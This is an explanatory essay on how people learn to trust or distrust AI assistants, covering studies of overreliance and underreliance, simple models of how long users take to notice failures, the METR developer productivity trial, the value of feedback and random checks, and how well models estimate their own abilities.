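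Evidence from actual work is older or less precise. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants who used GPT-4 were less likely to solve the problem than those who didn't, although GPT-4 helped on tasks within its abilities. Models have improved a great deal since, so they may now be able to solve that problem.

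Ibrahim and colleagues looked for overreliance in 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm. Three language models labeled each report, and the researchers counted it as overreliance only if all three labeled it that way. This method can show that overreliance causes harm outside the laboratory, but not how common it is, because the database doesn't record the times when people relied on AI and nothing went wrong.

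### What people lose by refusing good answers

Incident databases are even less useful for measuring underreliance, since hardly anyone reports a good answer that went unused. In experiments, though, the losses can be large. Some participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* got one-line hints that were always right, and they were shown this after each question. When a hint contradicted their answer, they adopted it only about 30% of the time and otherwise kept their wrong answer. This didn't improve over the four questions.

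The researchers had picked questions that these participants got wrong with high confidence, and the hints came without reasons. When the assistant could argue for the same kind of right answer, people adopted it 74% to 90% of the time. An assistant's arguments can lead people to abandon wrong answers as well as right ones, so making people more resistant to AI arguments in general would also make them less likely to correct their mistakes.

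In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants knew little about the questions but lost little accuracy by overruling the model. They went along with it in 82% of their answers. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time on the same questions. Across all their answers, that six-point difference amounts to about one question in 100. Participants had some sense of which answers were weak, since the models were right more often overall, on about half of the questions, but they seldom had a better answer.

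For the same reason, many of the wrong answers they accepted did them little harm. People without special knowledge get about 35% of such questions right, according to earlier research that Steyvers and colleagues cite. With a model's help, participants got 45% to 51% right. Judged against how well they would do alone, most of them weren't over-relying, even though they accepted many errors. When the models expressed the right amount of doubt, participants got better at recognizing doubtful answers but not at answering the questions. To answer better, they would have needed another source to check.

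Suspicion of AI can make people more accurate when they can check its answers themselves. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants with a less favourable view of AI changed more of its annotations, including some that were right, but they were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors. By contrast, the people in Dietvorst and colleagues' admissions study who rejected the more accurate statistical model gave up about 40 cents each in expected pay.

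## How long users take to discover where a system fails

The student's assistant corrects two essays in every 100 badly. If she checks every correction properly, she can expect to find a bad one after about 50 essays. If she catches only one bad correction in ten, she can expect it to take about 500 essays, which is probably more than she will write before she graduates.

### How long the first failure takes

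Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is wrong, and $d$ the chance that the user notices when it is. Each use then has a chance of $pd$ of producing a failure that she notices. If failures are independent of one another, the average number of uses up to the first noticed failure is:

$$\text{average uses}=\frac{1}{p\,d}$$

| Failure rate | She notices every failure | She notices half | She notices one in ten |
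|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 2% | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Many users will notice their first failure much earlier or later than average. If a system fails in 2% of uses and users have a one-in-ten chance of noticing each failure, half of them will notice one within about 350 uses, but 37% will have noticed none after 500 uses and 14% none after 1,000.

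Even for a user who checks everything, how soon an error turns up depends partly on luck. If 2% of essays contain an error, the chance that 50 checked essays contain none is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. A student would have to check 149 essays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

Essays she only skims are much weaker evidence. If she catches one bad correction in ten, 50 essays without a noticed error give her about as much evidence as five that she checked perfectly. If she counts every such essay as a full success, her belief will eventually settle at 99.8% instead of 98%, however many essays she hands over, and she will think failures are ten times rarer than they are.

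Users take longer to discover where a better model fails. If the failure rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the average number of uses before discovery rises from 500 to 5,000. It could rise further, because the remaining errors may be the hardest to notice.

This doesn't make the better model worse for her. If she notices a fraction $d$ of failures, she misses an average of $(1-d)/d$ before she catches one, which is nine when she catches one in ten. This average doesn't depend on how often the model fails, so a better model spreads the same nine failures over more uses. The number grows only if she gets worse at noticing failures, and it reaches 19 if she catches one in 20. But after a long stretch without noticing a failure, she may start giving the assistant more important work, and each failure she misses would then do more damage.

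*Not Wrong, But Untrue*, a 2025 study of AI tools that answer questions about documents, found that invented claims cluster within responses. Responses with at least one invented claim had four on average for Google's Gemini, three for Google's NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. If the student has a 10% chance of spotting each of four errors, she has a 34% chance of spotting at least one. At a failure rate of 2%, she would notice a bad response after about 145 uses on average, instead of the 500 it would take if each bad response had only one error.

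### From one failure to the kind of task that fails

Suppose the assistant sends the student to a closed museum in Lima. The assistant might be unreliable on Peru, museums, opening hours or public holidays. One failure fits all four explanations, so she needs to see more failures, and some successes on similar requests, to choose among them.

Suppose her requests fall into 20 equally common kinds. The assistant fails 40% of the time at one kind and never at the others, so its overall failure rate is 2%. If she has to notice three failures to see what they have in common, she needs 150 uses on average when she checks everything and 1,500 when she catches one failure in ten.

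Someone who already suspected the right kind of request could discover the problem far sooner. If they checked six requests of that kind, they would find at least one failure 95% of the time. The student's search is slow because 19 out of 20 of her requests are of kinds that never fail.

A user may form her opinion of a system before some kinds of request have come up. If a kind makes up 1% of her requests, there is about a 60% chance that it won't appear in the first 50. A failure on such a task will surprise her even if she has checked every answer.

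Improvement also slows this search if the remaining failures are in narrower areas. If the assistant failed at one kind of request in 200 instead of one in 20, and the chance of noticing a failure were still one in ten, it would take 15,000 uses to notice three failures. The company will probably have replaced the model long before then, and the new one may fail in different areas.

The failures may also have no pattern. Three bad answers nearly always have something in common, such as being long or involving a date, so users can easily find a pattern that isn't there.

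### Quitting too early and checking too little

A user who gives up on a system stops getting evidence about it. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. They called this the *hot stove effect*.

Suppose many users try an assistant that is right 80% of the time. They notice every error, and they keep using the assistant as long as they believe it is right at least half the time. Each starts with an estimate of 50%, which carries as much weight as two answers. A fifth of them get a wrong first answer, lower their estimate to 33% and quit. Another 5% quit later, once they have seen more wrong answers than right ones. The other 75% keep using it, and their estimates approach 80%. The quarter who quit see no more answers, so they permanently believe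 that the assistant is right less than half the time. Users who overestimate it keep using it and correct their estimates.

High expectations protect against this. If the same users start at 67%, with a belief worth three answers, only about 6% ever quit.

A user doesn't have to quit completely for the bias to appear. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that using something less after a bad start is enough. In his illustration, a learner sees $k$ results from an option whose true average is zero. She then sees $h$ more if the average so far is above zero, and $l$ more if it isn't. The overall average she ends up with is, in expectation:

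$$E[\bar{x}]=-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

Some learners see two results at first, then ten more if the start was good or one more if it was bad. Their expected average is 0.14 standard deviations of the results below the truth, and 59% of them end up too low. This happens because ten new results offset a lucky start far more than one new result offsets an unlucky one. Learners who follow Bayes' rule aren't biased on average, but Denrell shows that most of them still end up too low when everything follows a normal distribution.

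The bias reverses if the learner looks more closely after a bad start than after a good one. Denrell doesn't discuss AI, but many people check an assistant's work this way. The student rereads every correction after an error but skims after a clean run. If the assistant is lucky at first, she doesn't correct her first impression and overestimates it.

The bias from skimming is probably worse than the formula implies, because Denrell's learner ignores results she hasn't seen, while the student is likely to count an unread correction as a good one. People are also poor at allowing for missing evidence. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes an experiment by Enke in which participants made estimates from a selection of signals and neglected the ones they couldn't see when nothing on the screen reminded them that some were missing.

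| | She quits after an early error | She stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| What she no longer sees | Later successes | Later errors |
| Her belief ends up | Too low | Too high |
| Most likely when | Errors are obvious, she expected little, or errors are costly, and she can do the job herself | Errors look like right answers, checking is slow, and the first answers were good |
| What would correct it | Trying the system again | Checking some answers whatever she believes |

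The student can make both mistakes with the same assistant. She gives up on its itineraries after one included a closed museum, and she stops reading its essay corrections because they have always been fine.

It isn't clear how many real users quit for good. In a survey of 61 people reported in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), 37 had encountered plausible but false output. Eleven said they stopped using the AI in response, but the survey doesn't show whether they came back. Slow learning makes quitting less likely, and participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment updated their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. But Denrell and March point out that slow learners also stay longer with options that really are bad.

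Not checking can be sensible. If a check takes five minutes and one essay in 50 is wrong, the student spends over four hours for each error she finds. If an undetected error would lose her one hour, she is right to stop checking. But she would be wrong to treat finding no errors after that as evidence that the assistant makes none.

### What people notice

The one-in-ten chance of noticing is only an illustration, and the real chance depends heavily on what the user already knows. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, correct arguments persuaded people more than incorrect ones only on questions they had felt sure about.

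Without feedback, people form only a crude impression of an adviser's errors. In the same research, participants who got no feedback gave the same rating for how often the model was mistaken, 4.0 out of 7, whether it had been wrong in half or all of the first four conversations. With feedback, the ratings were 4.6 and 5.6 respectively. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found no learning over time in aggregate when an AI gave "Over 21" or "Under 21" recommendations and participants got no explicit feedback.

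Everyday users may do a little better than participants in the persuasion experiments. People can judge an adviser by whether it agrees with what they already know, which works if they are usually right when they feel sure. The experiments removed this clue by choosing questions so that participants' confident answers were wrong half the time.

Operators of reliable machines get little practice at finding faults, which may be one reason the crew of the *Royal Majesty* missed the fault in their navigation system. People can also start checking less within a single session with a language model. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), participants planned work for a group of AI agents. They often checked intermediate results early on, but less in the second half as they hurried to finish. They nevertheless described themselves as habitual checkers, rating themselves 5.3 out of 7 on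 average.

Surveys of whether people check AI output should be read with caution. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States and found that most knew that generative AI makes mistakes and many said they checked for them. Three of the five researchers work for Google, which sells such systems. Surveys cited in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* found less checking. In one, fewer than a third of users verified AI-generated content, and in another, 66% of employees relied on it without checking. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI tool for literature reviews said they would accept its summaries and reports unchecked. Participants who expected to save more time were more willing to do so.

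Fluent errors look right, so even experts often miss them. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) had experts judge a model's answers to scholarly questions. The answers were full of invented citation details, but the experts rarely caught them unprompted. One noticed only because the model had got the expert's own name wrong. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. They also tended to confuse separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance.

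### Developers who thought AI made them faster

People can notice a system's errors and still misjudge whether it helps. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomized trial for METR with 16 programmers (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools, which were mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

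| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The programmers did notice bad output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI.

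The programmers had no comparison. A programmer does each task only once, with the AI or without it, so she never sees how long it would have taken the other way. She has to guess how much time the AI saved her, although she can count the suggestions she rejected.

The slowdown is uncertain because 16 programmers is a small sample. The researchers put it between 2% and 39%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyzed the data with another method and got an interval that just includes zero, from −0.2% to +41.6%. There is stronger evidence that the programmers misjudged the effect, since their estimate of −20% lies well outside both intervals.

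METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, recruiting ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time AI appeared to shorten tasks by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made their hours hard to count.

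The returning programmers' old belief that AI saved them 20% of their time may therefore have become roughly true. If so, it is because the tools improved, not because the programmers discovered their mistake. They are also less likely to discover the next mistake, because someone who no longer does a kind of task by hand loses the only comparison that could show whether AI is helping with it.

### Feedback and random checks

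Feedback can quickly change how often people accept a system's answers. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. When they disagreed with the always-wrong model, they switched to its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. With the always-right model, the rate rose from 80% to 95%. In the version without feedback, neither rate changed systematically.

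Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for the same effect across 74 earlier studies. They compared how well people did with AI to how well the people or the AI did alone, whichever was better. Only ten of the studies told participants how their answers turned out.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
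|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | +0.30 | −0.31 |

The figures are in standard deviations, and a negative figure means that people working with AI did worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. Only −0.31 is clearly different from zero. None of the studies varied feedback within one experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

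Explanations plausibly help mainly when people can find out whether they were sound. In an exploratory result from *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more often, largely on questions it got wrong. That result doesn't hold for every task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that on questions from the LSAT, a law school admissions test, people who saw explanations agreed most often with the AI's correct answers and recovered most often from its wrong ones. In the same paper's study of RAVEN puzzles, adding an explanation to the AI's answer raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

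Feedback requires somebody to know the right answer. A student planning a trip can look up a museum's opening hours, but she may never learn whether another itinerary would have been better.

She can create feedback by checking a fixed share of answers at random. If she properly checks one essay in five and skims the rest, her chance of noticing a failure rises from 10% to 28%. Noticing the first failure then takes about 180 uses instead of 500, and requires 36 proper checks. Choosing the essays at random matters as much as how many she checks. The bias in Denrell's proof arises because how much the learner sees depends on her beliefs, and a fixed rule removes that dependence.

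### Records and lessons from other people's failures

A thousand students with 50 essays each would together notice about 100 failures, even if each student caught only one failure in ten. If they reported one in ten of the failures they noticed, a shared record would hold ten reports by the time most students had still found nothing. Ten reports about the same one of 20 kinds of task would be unlikely to occur by chance.

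Jones and colleagues, who ran the persuasion experiments, cite several studies in which participants relied more on systems that researchers had described as more accurate. Those descriptions covered each system as a whole. A record of accuracy by task would need categories that match what users ask for, and Zhou and colleagues' scales of demand are one candidate. It would also need regular updates, because the current model may fail at different tasks than last year's did.

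Training can teach users where a system fails before they meet any failures. If the student were told which of the 20 kinds of request fails, they would need six checks instead of a search of 1,500 uses. Mozannar and colleagues have worked on teaching people when to defer to an AI. Berger and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved people's performance with it on a control task.

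Even a list of possible errors seems to help. The experts who had missed the invented citations on their first, unprompted attempt evaluated answers again with a list of error types, and this time kinds of invented content were among the errors they identified most often. The comparison is loose because the experts had also been told to look for errors the second time. Such a list takes time to work through, and it can make people less alert to kinds of error that aren't on it.

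### Asking the model how sure it is

If a model could flag its doubtful answers, users would know which ones to check. Suppose the assistant flags 60% of its bad essay corrections and 10% of its good ones. The student would properly check the 11% of essays that are flagged and skim the rest. On average, she would notice a failure after about 78 uses, having properly checked only nine essays. But if she stopped looking at unflagged essays, she would never discover the 40% of failures that are not flagged.

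The flags are only as accurate as the model's estimates of its own ability. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked GPT, Claude and Llama models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than older and smaller ones, except among the Claude models.

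The models learned from failure to different degrees. In a second experiment, each model received nine offers of paid work, one after another, and could see its earlier results. It gained a dollar for each task it solved and lost one for each it failed, and the researchers chose tasks so that it could solve half. By the ninth offer, every model still estimated its chance of success at more than half. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end, mainly because they turned down more work rather than because they got much better at choosing it.

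On longer programming tasks, the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along, which makes it harder for users to learn how much to discount their confidence. Participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials, but that AI's overconfidence stayed constant.

The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the first two experiments. They allowed it on the longer tasks, but it didn't make the models' estimates more accurate. All the tasks were in programming, so models may judge themselves more or less accurately on other tasks, such as planning a trip.

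### Making people check

Designers can also make it harder for users to accept an AI's answer without checking it, for example by asking for the user's own answer first. *Usable Is Not Enough* cites research in which designs that forced people to think reduced overreliance, but people rated these designs less useful than quicker ones.

The extra work has to come before the user decides whether an answer is wrong. Later work can backfire, as it did in *Bias in the Loop* when people had to correct the errors they flagged.

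A gentler approach is to show the evidence next to the answer. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), participants who saw web search results with a language model's output were better at spotting its false claims. They also rated the model lower, however they had obtained the results. The researchers suggest that the extra reading may have put people off, but that people might welcome it when they actually want to know the answer.

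A lower rating hurts the company that sells the model, so the company has a reason to leave the search results out. The lower rating doesn't harm users if the model deserved it.
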